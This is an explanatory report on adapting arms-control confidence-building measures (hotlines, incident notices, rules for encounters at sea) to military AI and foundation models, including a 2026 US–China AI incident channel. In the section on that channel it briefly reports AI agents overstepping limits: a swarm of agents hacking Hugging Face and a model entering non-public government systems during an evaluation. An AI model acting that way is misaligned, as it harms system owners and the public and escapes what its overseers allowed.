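# Confidence-Building Measures from Arms Control, Adapted to AI

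## What confidence-building measures are, and why they are proposed for AI

Confidence-building measures (CBMs) are steps that states take, usually voluntarily, to make their military behaviour easier for rivals to interpret. Examples include hotlines between leaders, advance notice of exercises and invitations to foreign observers. States use these measures because two governments can end up in a war that neither wants when each has to guess what the other is doing and why. Troops massing for an exercise, for instance, look much like troops massing for an attack. A government that guesses wrong may respond to a threat that doesn't exist, and the other side may then mistake that response for the attack it had feared.

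The UN's disarmament office defines confidence-building measures (CBMs) as planned procedures for preventing hostilities, averting escalation, reducing military tension and building trust between countries. Puscas's *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 study for the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), starts from that definition, which is so broad that almost any friendly gesture could qualify. In *Rethinking Confidence-Building Measures* (1997), Desjardins warned that enthusiasts had oversold the idea. The Stimson Center's *The Preconditions of Confidence-Building* (1998) cites a more specific complaint from Desjardins's book, that security specialists were relabelling a disproportionate number of state initiatives as CBMs.

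The writers who later applied CBMs to AI took their working classification from this sceptic. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre use it in CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. It has four families:

- information-sharing and communication, such as a hotline or a notice that an exercise is coming;
- inspections and observers, such as an invitation to a rival's officers to watch the exercise;
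- rules of conduct, which set out how forces behave when they meet;
- limits on readiness and operations, such as a cap on the size of exercises.

States were using confidence-building measures before the term existed. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and on rules for encounters between their navies in 1972. The term entered diplomatic language in 1975, when 35 states at the Conference on Security and Cooperation in Europe signed the Helsinki Final Act. They undertook, without legal obligation, to give at least 21 days' notice of manoeuvres by more than 25,000 troops, and they agreed on voluntary arrangements for observers. States could still hold manoeuvres, but their neighbours learned from the notice what each one was. Once neighbours had come to expect these notices, they could treat a large troop movement without one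 as a warning.

### Arms control and verification

Arms control differs from CBMs in that it limits what a state may have or do, usually with some way for others to check that the state is keeping to the limit. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, define arms control as agreements to control the research, development, production, fielding or use of certain weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans a class of weapons and provides for inspections. The ban on cluster munitions has no formal inspections but obliges states to be open about eliminating their stockpiles. Under the SALT I treaty on strategic arms, each side relied on its own intelligence services to check the other's compliance. A Helsinki notice limits nothing, so other states can check only whether the notice came and whether it was true.

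Some CBMs come closer to arms control than the test suggests. A 1986 agreement in Stockholm limited the number of troops in military activities and made its provisions verifiable, and the Vienna Document of 1990 combined on-site inspections with a yearly exchange of military information. By 1999 the Vienna rules restricted how many exercises of more than 40,000 troops a state could hold within three calendar years. Diplomats still call these measures CBMs because they restrict what an army does in peacetime without limiting its weapons. Puscas notes that states have promoted such "constraint" measures less often in multilateral talks than transparency and cooperation measures.

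Verification does three things that a CBM may not. It detects breaches, ideally early enough for others to respond. It deters governments from cheating, because they might be caught. And it reassures a state that is keeping its commitments that its rival is doing the same, so that restraint does not feel foolish. A CBM offers mainly reassurance, and a weaker kind, since it depends on what the rival chooses to show. Observers at an exercise can detect something, but only at that exercise. CBMs provide almost no deterrence, though there is perhaps some. Puscas reports that, in the experience of UNIDIR's specialists in other fields, governments that abruptly abandoned long-standing voluntary practices met stern political reactions. Ending an established practice of disclosure can therefore have political consequences even when no treaty requires the disclosure.

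### Why limits on AI are hard to check

Nuclear inspectors could use physical measurements to tell banned weapons from permitted ones. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, give the example of two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, which looked identical from the outside. The treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned only the SS-20, and inspectors told the two apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads with a detector. A neural network emits no such signature. Researchers are trying to reverse-engineer networks into parts people can understand, but Fujimoto and Benz judge that these methods do not yet produce evidence that experts everywhere would accept.

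Lamberth and Scharre set out the older form of the argument in 2023. A "smart" weapon may look exactly like a "dumb" one, because the difference is in the software. Even if inspectors get access to the software and find that it follows the rules, the state can update it after they leave, far more quickly than it could build another missile. An inspection thorough enough to verify compliance would also show a competitor where the weapon is vulnerable. All arms control has this last problem, but for AI the inspectors would need to see the part that makes the system valuable.

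Trained models are also harder to limit by treaty than missiles, which can be counted, because a model is a file that can be copied. When Meta tried to restrict access to its language model LLaMA, someone leaked it on the message board 4chan. Developers released open equivalents of OpenAI's GPT-3 and DALL·E within 14 and 15 months of the originals, respectively. Much of Cold War arms control needed only two superpowers to agree, but a limit on AI models would have to bind many more parties.

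Lamberth and Scharre leave open the possibility of control. States could regulate what is visible, for instance by prohibiting all small armed drones, whatever software they carry. They could also set rules for how an autonomous ship behaves near other ships, or restrict the specialised chips that developers need in large numbers to train the most capable models. Each approach has limits. A software update can change a ship's behaviour overnight, and outsiders cannot observe what an algorithm does inside a nuclear command post. Restricting chips is effective during training but much less so afterwards, because running a finished model takes far less computing power than training it.

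A more recent version of the argument emphasises economics. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection published by the research organisation RAND, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in an arms control "dead zone". Nuclear technology has observable infrastructure and occupies a narrow niche, whereas civilian and military AI are deeply integrated and often do the same thing. Monitors would therefore have to look into a country's economic secrets as well as its military ones. Vaynman and Volpe propose, rather than trying to control AI as such, a "cartel" of leading states and companies whose standards would make military systems recognisable through distinct hardware or verifiable watermarks. This would help inspectors identify military systems, but it would also require militaries to make their own systems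 identifiable to their adversaries, and it is not obvious why they would want to.

### The argument for starting with CBMs

Confidence-building measures (CBMs), which date from the Cold War, are a more modest option if limits on military AI are out of reach for now. Horowitz, Kahn and Mahoney (2020), in *The Future of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, proposed them as one model for managing the technology's risks. They argued that until a new technology has been used in combat, states cannot be sure how it changes the unwritten rules of warfare, and that talking to one another may help them learn faster. Enthusiasts tend to omit the paper's warning that, judging by the conditions that produced the early CBMs, such measures are unlikely to succeed today unless states adapt them.

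In a 2021 article in *The Washington Quarterly*, Horowitz and Lauren Kahn developed the case for AI confidence-building measures and distinguished three dangers. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) reproduces their definitions of these dangers.

An *accident* happens when the system itself malfunctions. In 1983 the Soviet early-warning system falsely signalled an American nuclear attack. The watch officer, Stanislav Petrov, trusted his own judgement over the warning and reported a fault.

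*Inadvertent escalation* occurs when leaders or operators use a properly working system inappropriately and make a tense situation worse. For example, a commander might send an autonomous drone to patrol a disputed frontier, and the drone might follow its programming across the line when a human pilot who understood the politics would have turned back.

*Unintentional conflict* comes from a failure of signalling. If an autonomous vessel fires on another country's ship, that country's government cannot tell whether the other side's leaders meant it as a message or the software did something nobody intended, and it may go to war over an accident.

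The evidence for these dangers is mostly analogy. The Soviet warning system used no machine learning, and Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, concedes that it is too early to assess the integration of AI into nuclear forces empirically. Leaders who know the risks might even become more careful. But there is good evidence that people defer to machines when they should not. Horowitz cites the Patriot missile batteries that fired on friendly forces in 2003, when false confidence in the system's ability to tell friend from foe had tragic results. CNAS notes that drones have already been involved in escalatory incidents in the South China Sea, Syria and the Strait of Hormuz. More autonomy would make such incidents harder to interpret, and harder to stop if a vehicle has lost its link to its controllers.

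Voluntary measures are proposed partly because they can be adopted quickly. At CNAS's 2021 panel discussion *Artificial Intelligence and the Role of Confidence-Building Measures*, Kerstin Vignard of UNIDIR called the prospects for hard regulation at the UN slim, and not only for AI. Horowitz said that nobody had arms control for electricity. In *Mending the "Broken Arrow"* (2022), Kahn argued that a treaty keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons would be ideal, but that relations between the nuclear powers made one improbable. A joint declaration, in Kahn's account, would not require any government to give up anything it had, and the signatories could revise the text as the technology changed.

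Being able to revise an agreement matters because rules written early for a changing technology often fail to cover how it is later used. Before the First World War, European governments banned poison gas only when it was released by projectiles. Germany's first large chlorine attack, at Ypres, used canisters and was technically within the rules. Cold War diplomacy also offers some evidence that confidence-building measures can be agreed faster than arms reductions. Talks on reducing troops in central Europe began in 1973 and eventually failed, while the Helsinki measures outlasted them and grew stricter. However, governments can also easily drop an agreement that is easy to amend.

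In the UN talks on autonomous weapons, states that want a binding treaty, including Pakistan and the Non-Aligned Movement, have insisted that CBMs must not replace one. Russia and the United Kingdom have treated CBMs as worthwhile in their own right. Puscas observes that states' positions on CBMs have matched what they want from the talks as a whole. This gives some grounds for suspecting that CBMs could be used to avoid a treaty, since a state that wants no limits can support them while giving up little.

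### The shared interest, and where it failed

The case for confidence-building measures rests on one assumption, that rivals share an interest in avoiding a war neither side has chosen. This does not require them to stop competing. Writing for the new Biden administration, Horowitz and Kahn argued that cooperation on military AI could reduce the risk of inadvertent conflict while the United States continued to pursue military leadership.

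In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over nuclear weapons, which Horowitz cites as evidence that Washington and Beijing are interested in such measures. The US–China AI incident channel of September 2026 is a further sign of interest. But the 2024 agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because it ruled out something neither leader was planning to do. Kahn had pointed out two years earlier that human control was already standard practice and that writing it down would require no concession. The agreement therefore doesn't show whether the two leaders would accept a measure that did require one.

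Even when states have a real shared interest, CBMs may limit the harm from a conflict without preventing it. India and China had a series of CBMs for their disputed border, but these did not prevent the fighting of 2020. Both sides did generally keep to earlier agreements against using firearms, and CNAS judges that this probably reduced the number of deaths.

The talks on cyber operations went less well. According to Global Partners Digital (2019), the idea of confidence-building in cyberspace first appeared in a UN expert report in 2010, and a second report in 2013 proposed six measures. These included voluntary exchanges of national views on threats, contact between national computer emergency teams, and more information-sharing about security incidents. European states adopted their own set the same year, which included exchanging lists of terminology because they had no agreed vocabulary.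 States later moved on to directories of contact points and exercises for using them.

There were many confidence-building measures for cyberspace, but CNAS found that effective norms of behaviour were missing, because there were no agreed definitions and some countries preferred to avoid limits on what they did there. The United States, China and Russia had no clearly shared interest in cyberspace. A state that gains from secretly breaking into its rivals' networks has little reason to make its conduct there more predictable.

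It is unclear whether confidence-building measures would work for AI. Like cyberspace, AI has no exact boundary, and much of it is invisible. But the owner of an autonomous warship would want to avoid it opening fire by mistake. The assumption of a shared interest looks soundest for such accidents and encounters, and much weaker where AI gives a state an advantage that depends on concealment.

### From military systems to foundation models

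Earlier proposals concerned armed forces and what they might deploy. In 2023, OpenAI's Geopolitics Team and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab at the University of California held a workshop that widened this scope, with participants from AI companies, government, academia and civil society. Shoker and colleagues published the proceedings that August. The named contributors included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Hugging Face, as well as researchers from security think tanks. Some participants chose to stay anonymous.

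The subject was now foundation models, large models trained on broad data that users can adapt to many tasks. Such a model is not a weapon, and the UN forum that discusses autonomous weapons does not cover most of what it can do. It could still feed a crisis, by spreading knowledge of how to build unconventional weapons or by adding to misperception between governments. Since private companies develop most of these models, the participants expected companies as well as states to carry out the measures. The abstract lists six:

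- crisis hotlines;
- incident sharing;
- model, transparency and system cards, in which developers publish an account of a model's uses, limits and test results;
- content provenance and watermarks, which help people establish where a text or image came from;
- collaborative red teaming, in which several parties try to make a model fail or do harm, and table-top exercises, in which officials or experts rehearse a crisis;
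- dataset and evaluation sharing.

The body of the report counts seven, because it separates red teaming from table-top exercises.

Shoker and colleagues argue that making a model more capable and making it safer are separate lines of research, so rivals can share their safety work without giving away their work on performance. Much of this list depends on that premise. It is plausible for watermarking but less so for evaluations, because a test of whether a model can help someone build a weapon also measures what the model can do, and a government might reasonably want to keep the result secret.

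The list is also narrower than its Cold War models. The workshop took the categories of communication, observation and cooperation from a UN catalogue of military CBMs and added transparency. It left out the catalogue's category for military constraints, which corresponds to Desjardins's limits on readiness and operations. None of the measures it proposed would require a company or a government to hold anything back from use.

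## Hotlines and incident notices: from the 1963 hotline to the US–China AI channel

Two of the measures on the workshop's list, crisis hotlines and incident sharing, are meant for when something alarming has happened and a government has to work out what it was before deciding how to respond. Rival powers have had such links for more than sixty years, so there is a record for judging the AI versions.

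### The 1963 hotline

During the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow could take hours to arrive. The Soviet embassy sent its cables by commercial telegraph, and a messenger came to collect them. *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, Lawfare, 2024) quotes the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, who recalled that the embassy "could only pray" the messenger would go straight to the Western Union office and not stop to chat with a girl.

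According to *Hot Line Agreements*, a history on the Federation of American Scientists' website, both governments had proposed a faster link before the crisis as part of their plans for general and complete disarmament, and the Soviet proposal was inseparable from the rest of the Soviet plan. In December 1962 the United States proposed the link again as a standalone measure, and the two sides signed an agreement on 20 June 1963. Kennedy (1963) called it a limited but practical step towards reducing the risk of war by accident or miscalculation.

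In the *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963), each government agreed to keep the link working continuously on its own territory and to deliver any message promptly to its head of government. Most of the annex concerns equipment. The main circuit was a telegraph cable from Washington through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow, and a radio circuit through Tangier was the backup. Washington wrote in English and Moscow in Russian, so each side gave the other four sets of telegraph terminals that printed in the sender's language, with a year's supply of spare parts. The United States sold the Soviet Union the encoding machines. Each government prepared the key tapes for its own messages and passed them to the other through the other's embassy. The two governments could therefore share an encrypted line without revealing how they protected their other messages.

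The hotline began as a pair of teleprinter lines, not the red telephone of popular belief, according to Crypto Museum's *Washington-Moscow Hotline*. Speech would have needed interpreting on the spot, and a leader could not have taken back a careless remark. Written messages gave the sender time to choose the words and gave the recipient's translators and advisers the exact text. Operators sent test messages every hour, day and night, to find faults before a crisis.

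The two governments improved the hardware several times. In 1971 they agreed to add two satellite circuits, one on each country's system, with several terminals in each country to make the link harder to destroy. The circuits came into service in 1978, and the cable stayed as a backup. From 1986 the leaders could also send maps and charts by fax.

The United States and the Soviet Union used the hotline sparingly. In its proposal of December 1962, the United States had reserved the link for emergencies moving too fast for normal diplomacy and argued that these did not need to be listed in advance. The U.S. Department of Defense ran the American end, and its declassified memo *Communications Between the US and USSR In Time of Crisis* (1977) likewise states that diplomatic channels were adequate when time was not critical.

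The best-documented early use of the hotline was during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967. When Israeli forces attacked the USS *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship, President Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that American carrier aircraft were flying towards the ship only to investigate. Without the message, Soviet commanders in the Mediterranean would have seen American warplanes heading for the war zone with no explanation. FAS concludes from this and the hotline's use in the 1973 war that it proved its worth. That is plausible, but the record shows only that leaders thought the hotline worth using, and nobody knows what Moscow would have done without it.

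### From a leaders' link to routine notices

A hotline lets two leaders talk but does not require them to. On 30 September 1971, the same day as the hotline upgrade, the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on reducing the risk of nuclear war. It required each side to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might lead to the detonation of a nuclear weapon, and to give advance notice of planned missile launches that would extend beyond its own territory in the other's direction. Ruhl proposes this agreement as a model for one on AI incidents.

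Governments rarely have to report nuclear accidents, which are embarrassing, but they often have to give notice of missile tests, which the other side will usually see anyway. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow, where officials on duty around the clock would exchange notices of missile tests. The centers had their own link, separate from the leaders' hotline, and sent many more notices under later arms control treaties.

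A leader's message on the hotline was itself a sign of crisis, whereas duty officers exchanged launch notices routinely, in an agreed format. Because these notices were expected, a missing one was a warning, as with the Helsinki notices of manoeuvres.

### Hotlines and incident sharing for AI

In the workshop proceedings of 2023, Shoker and colleagues suggest that leaders could use an AI hotline to establish "who" or "what" had caused an escalation, a task the 1963 link rarely had. This would be needed because, when people and software make a decision together, it is hard to tell afterwards what each contributed. Their example is Iran Air Flight 655, which the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down in 1988, killing 290 civilians. By their account, the ship's Aegis combat system at first identified the airliner as a military aircraft. The commander of a nearby American ship correctly judged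 that it was civilian, but kept quiet because he trusted the *Vincennes*'s system more than his own judgement. Even the United States needed an investigation to establish what the system and the crew had each contributed. A rival government with an hour to decide would have much less information, and a hotline could pass on only what the other side had found out.

The participants also worried that, where three major militaries face one another, one might exploit the crisis communications of the other two. It could do so by forging messages, and AI makes voices and faces easier to forge. A line with agreed encryption and known terminals, like the 1963 hotline, offers some protection that an ordinary video call does not.

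Incident sharing is the counterpart of the routine notice. Airlines, hospitals and cybersecurity firms already exchange reports of accidents and near misses so that others can avoid them. The participants proposed a database of international security incidents caused by foundation models, with attention to unusual vulnerabilities and behaviours that developers had not expected. As of April 2023, public databases of AI incidents consisted mainly of journalists' investigations, so they held little about incidents that companies or militaries had kept secret. The participants also suggested creating a body to collect reports from several parties. It would resemble the computer emergency response teams that many countries run, which receive reports of breaches and warn others who may be at risk.

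One of the three questions the workshop left open was what counts as an incident. The term could cover events as different as a model becoming able to help design a biochemical agent and a large disinformation campaign that uses an old model. The new capability may call for a warning before anyone is harmed.

It was also unclear why anyone would report an incident. A report mostly benefits others, while the company or government that makes it bears the embarrassment. Emergency response teams overcome this problem partly because their members face common attackers. Two rival states may share some attackers, but each also has reason to suspect the other.

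The last question was how to verify reports while protecting trade secrets and users' privacy. Other industries use anonymised data, confidentiality agreements, security audits and trusted third parties. These methods suit reports that can wait a week, but a government under apparent attack will want details within hours, and those may be the details the other side wants to hide. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) recommends that the US government involve leading AI developers in its talks with China, because they know which details would reveal sensitive information, but keep in mind that the companies have their own interests.

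### The US–China AI incident channel

China and the United States held one official dialogue on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, and then none for more than two years. Xiao writes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to start a new one when they met in Beijing in May 2026. Lim and Kok report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (2026) that the leaders discussed a new dialogue at that meeting but did not formalize it. In July, a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Both companies are American, but if the victim had been Chinese, Beijing would have had to decide whether the US government was behind the attack.

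On 20 September, after meeting the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told reporters that Washington had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. He did not explain how it would work. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) confirmed the next day that Chinese and US teams had discussed AI.

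The two governments then announced the agreement at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets their statements side by side, and the wording nearly matches. The White House announced "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" and a Super Intelligence Dialogue. SI, for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI and does not imply that the systems surpass people. The Chinese State Council wrote of "AI incidents" and a China–US AI Dialogue. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, wrote "AI-related incidents" in *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

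In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use its term. The Chinese texts do not use it. Neither government has defined an incident, and the difference in wording could matter when someone has to. For example, a criminal who uses a chatbot to write malicious code has caused an AI-related incident, but it is less clear whether this is an AI incident.

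Bessent gave more detail in a speech on 10 November, which Reuters covered in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said the agreement would let each government warn the other directly when something serious happened, and the dialogue would help "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also expected the two governments to exchange methods for testing models, and said the meeting in Shenzhen the following week would advance the dialogue.

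Trump and Xi met there on 19 November. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for closer communication and coordination against AI's security risks, and Trump named super intelligence, farm products and energy as areas for cooperation. Xinhua did not mention the channel. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global regulation of AI at the same gathering. The atmosphere was friendly, but Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) lists AI chips and export controls among the disputes the leaders left unresolved.

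By early December, neither government had announced that the channel was operating. Neither had published a threshold for an alert, named the offices that would send and receive one, or said what either side must do afterwards. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) identified these gaps two days before the Shenzhen meeting. Officials may have settled some of them in private.

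A June 2026 case in the same article shows why it is hard to set a threshold for alerts. During an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service that publishes health insurance statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached patients' records. Reasonable officials could disagree about whether to send an alert, because a foreign model had broken into a government system but had apparently done too little harm to justify urgently notifying a head of government.

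In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) classifies the channel as a CBM rather than arms control because it does not restrain either country's AI development, change the balance of AI power between them, or include enforcement or verification. Lonergan also notes that China's government considers AI's dangers to the party's rule as well as to international security. This matters for setting the threshold for a serious incident, because Beijing might think a wave of AI-generated political criticism meets it while Washington might consider the same criticism ordinary speech.

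The American argument of 1962, that nobody needed to list the emergencies in advance, is less convincing for AI incidents. Leaders can recognise a nuclear crisis without a definition, but an AI incident will probably reach a duty officer first, as a technical report. Without a threshold for alerts, that officer will not know whether to send one, and the other government will not know whether it should have received one.

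### How much a notice should change a rival's mind

A calculation with invented numbers shows why this matters. Suppose an AI agent from state B gets into a network in state A and damages it, and A's government thinks there is a 50% chance that B's government did this on purpose. B can send a notice saying that it was an accident. An innocent B would do so 90% of the time, and otherwise stay silent because its officials are slow or ashamed. A guilty B would falsely send the same notice 60% of the time.

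If 50 of 100 such events are deliberate, A receives 45 honest notices and 30 false ones. Since 30 of the 75 notices are false, a notice should lower A's estimate that an event was deliberate from 50% to 40%. A hears nothing in the other 25 cases, 20 of which are deliberate, so silence should raise the estimate to 80%.

The notice helps little because a guilty state can send it almost as easily as an innocent one. Suppose instead that A accepts only notices backed by evidence that is hard to fake, and that a guilty B could supply such evidence just 10% of the time. A would then receive 45 honest notices and 5 false ones, and a notice would lower its estimate that B is guilty to 10%. With AI agents, the evidence might be the agent's activity logs, or B shutting the agent down at an agreed moment while A's engineers watch the intrusion stop. A guilty B could also shut the agent down, but it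 would lose its operation. Logs are harder to hand over because they may reveal how the model works or what else it was doing, so an innocent B might refuse. If that happened often, A would receive fewer than 45 honest notices.

The channel can also make matters worse. In the first version of the example, if B is innocent but fails to send a notice, A becomes more suspicious than it would have been without the channel. The more confidently A expected a notice, the more suspicious it becomes.

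### The call that China's military declined

In February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had drifted across the United States. The US Defense Secretary, Lloyd Austin, tried to reach China's defence minister by hotline, but the Chinese military refused the call.

Beijing had by then sent something like an accident notice, though in public. Its foreign ministry described the balloon as a civilian weather craft that the wind had blown off course. Washington did not believe this, and the statement alone gave it little reason to, since a government caught spying would have offered the same explanation. Because Beijing refused the call, the Americans had to decide what its silence meant.

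China's defence ministry said that Washington had not created the proper atmosphere for a conversation. Shoker and colleagues collect other explanations that researchers offered soon after the crisis. One is that the Chinese military thinks confidence-building measures put it at a disadvantage and normalise "increasingly brazen behavior", because American forces have less reason to keep their distance from China if a telephone call can smooth over every close encounter. Another researcher pointed to incentives inside the system, saying that American officers want above all to avoid escalation, while a Chinese official's impulse is to avoid blame for a mistake and to avoid being the one who takes the message to the leadership.

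On either view, an innocent China would often decline to talk too. To reflect this, the invented figures can be changed so that an innocent B sends a notice only 30% of the time and a guilty B 20%. A notice then still lowers A's estimate of the chance that B is guilty to 40%, but silence raises it only to 53%. The danger is that A's officials still expect B to behave as in the earlier example and put the chance at 80% after the same silence.

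An accident notice doesn't help a government that won't take the call, so China's reluctance also matters when another country causes the accident. Lim and Kok recall that after American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts to explain.

The usual reply is that governments should practise. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a Californian non-profit, advise Washington and Beijing to make a habit of talking before the first emergency. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend a standing dialogue modelled on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers have met since 1998 to discuss safety at sea. They find that the two countries can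 sustain such talks when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides benefit. ChinaTalk's *how trump and xi can do ai safety* proposes starting with a working group that shares information each side loses little by disclosing.

Using a channel routinely does more to ease officials' fear of blame than to address Chinese objections to American behaviour. An official who sends a notice every week takes little personal risk in sending one more, and after a few years each side would know what the other's silence usually means. But if Chinese commanders think that crisis links encourage American patrols, frequent use is what they object to.

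That objection may apply less to the AI incident channel. American ships and aircraft patrol near China's coast far more than Chinese ones patrol near America's, whereas either country's AI agents could damage the other's networks. The negotiators were economic officials, so civilians may end up running the channel, which might make Beijing readier to answer. Civilian control would help less if an agent damaged a military network, because the armed forces would then have a large say in the response. At the September summit, the two governments separately promised to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Neither government has explained how the two links would work together.

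## Rules of conduct for encounters: from the Incidents at Sea Agreement to autonomous systems

Rules of conduct should make incidents rarer and breaches easier to recognise, whereas a hotline is useful once an incident has happened. The best-known example of such rules is the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in Moscow on 25 May 1972.

### The 1972 agreement

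During the 1960s, American and Soviet crews often harassed one another. Pilots flew low over the other side's ships, both navies staged mock attacks, and captains "shouldered" rival vessels, bumping them on purpose. *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo, 2012) describes two encounters that ended badly. In May 1968 a Soviet bomber made several close passes of the carrier USS *Essex*, then crashed into the Norwegian Sea while attempting another, killing its whole crew. In the Sea of Japan, Soviet warships collided with the destroyer USS *Walker*, which was trying to keep them from disrupting flights from the carrier *Hornet*.

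Washington proposed talks in March 1968, and Moscow accepted in November 1970, according to FAS. The agreement contains four main kinds of duty:

- Ships keep well clear of one another, stay out of the other side's formations and do not hinder a ship that is launching or recovering aircraft. A ship on surveillance may go on watching, but from a safe distance.
- Crews do not simulate attacks, launch objects towards passing ships, light up their bridges or perform aerobatics above them.
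- Ships in sight of one another use agreed international signals, and also signal when submarines are exercising nearby.
- Each side gives notice, as a rule three to five days ahead, of planned actions on the high seas that could endanger ships or aircraft.

Neither navy had to give up a ship or stop following the other's fleet. *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet* records that the United States insisted on leaving encounters between submarines out of the rules. The rules also gave no distances. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, the negotiators settled for general descriptions of good conduct, on the understanding that they could return to distances later. An experienced captain can judge what "well clear" means in a given sea, but a programmer has to give the software a number or a way of calculating one, and two navies may choose different numbers.

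Naval attachés in the two capitals passed on information about incidents, and delegations met every year to review them. At the first review they agreed on a protocol, signed in 1973, that also banned simulated attacks on civilian ships. The two sides kept these meetings out of the press. The U.S. Naval Institute quotes an American diplomat who attended in the mid-1980s and heard a Soviet admiral admit that one of his pilots had broken the agreement and would be punished. Such an admission would be harder today, when a navy is likely to learn of its own crew's alleged misconduct from a video the other side has posted.

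### What the agreement achieved

Pedrozo reports that incidents fell from 100 a year to 40 within two years. The Arab–Israeli war of October 1973 severely tested the agreement. Nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean in support of opposing sides, but no serious incident occurred between them. The Naval Historical Foundation's *Trust Began with a Lie* (2016) also finds a substantial fall in incidents over the first decade, and naval historians judge that those that still occurred were less severe.

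It is uncertain how much of this was due to the agreement. The two governments signed it at a summit that marked the high point of détente, so their navies might have behaved better in 1973 anyway. Both navies had also just had several years of accidents to learn from. The annual figures depend on what each navy chose to count as an incident, and there is no similar pair of rival fleets without an agreement for comparison.

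The 1980s provide better evidence, because détente had collapsed by then. In 1985, two years after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, US Navy Secretary John Lehman said that incidents were far less frequent than in the 1960s and early 1970s. His department ran the agreement and had reason to praise it, but friendly relations cannot explain a low count in 1985. Relations were much warmer in 1988, yet Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ships off Crimea. The Americans were asserting a right of passage through waters that the Soviet Union considered its own, and the agreement covered only the high seas.

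Other governments evidently thought the model worth copying. The European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union* lists twelve NATO members, including the United States, that signed such an agreement. The reviews continued after the Soviet Union dissolved. According to the U.S. Navy's *INCSEA 2018 Statement* (2018), American and Russian delegations met in Moscow in July 2018 to discuss matters such as Russian interceptions of American aircraft.

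Pedrozo, a former US Navy lawyer, nevertheless argues against a similar agreement with China. The Americans and Soviets both wanted free use of the oceans, whereas Beijing objects to foreign military activity in its exclusive economic zone, which extends up to 200 nautical miles from the coast. The 1972 rules also bound only armed forces. In March 2009 two Chinese cargo ships, directed by government vessels, tried to snag a cable towed by the American surveillance ship *Impeccable*, then stopped in the ship's path. CNAS notes that the United States and China signed maritime safety agreements in 1998 and 2014, and incidents continued. If rules for uncrewed vessels covered only navies, they would likewise exclude any vessels operated by coastguards or private companies.

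### An incidents agreement for autonomous systems

In their 2021 report for CNAS, Horowitz and Scharre suggested an "international autonomous incidents agreement", mainly for the air and the sea. They meant it for cases where a rival cannot tell whether a machine was following orders, malfunctioning, or working as programmed in a situation nobody had foreseen.

The shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655 shows how hard it can be to separate these causes, even on a crewed ship. The USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off, and according to the 2023 workshop, the ship's Aegis system mislabelled the aircraft. But the US Navy's investigation found that Aegis had correctly recorded the airliner climbing while crew members reported that it was descending towards them. An operator had also linked the airliner to a military transponder code that probably came from another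 aircraft. If both accounts are right, the system gave the crew a wrong label, and the crew then misread data that would have helped correct it. Iran's government maintained that the Americans had fired knowingly.

Horowitz and Scharre also draw on prize law, the rules that European states developed for ships at war. A captain in the age of sail was out of contact with his government for months, so he sailed with rules on which ships he could attack, how to treat cargo and how to protect a captured crew. An autonomous system out of contact needs similar instructions. Ideally, a state that broke the rules would harm itself. An army that refuses to take prisoners, for example, gives its enemies a reason to fight to the end.

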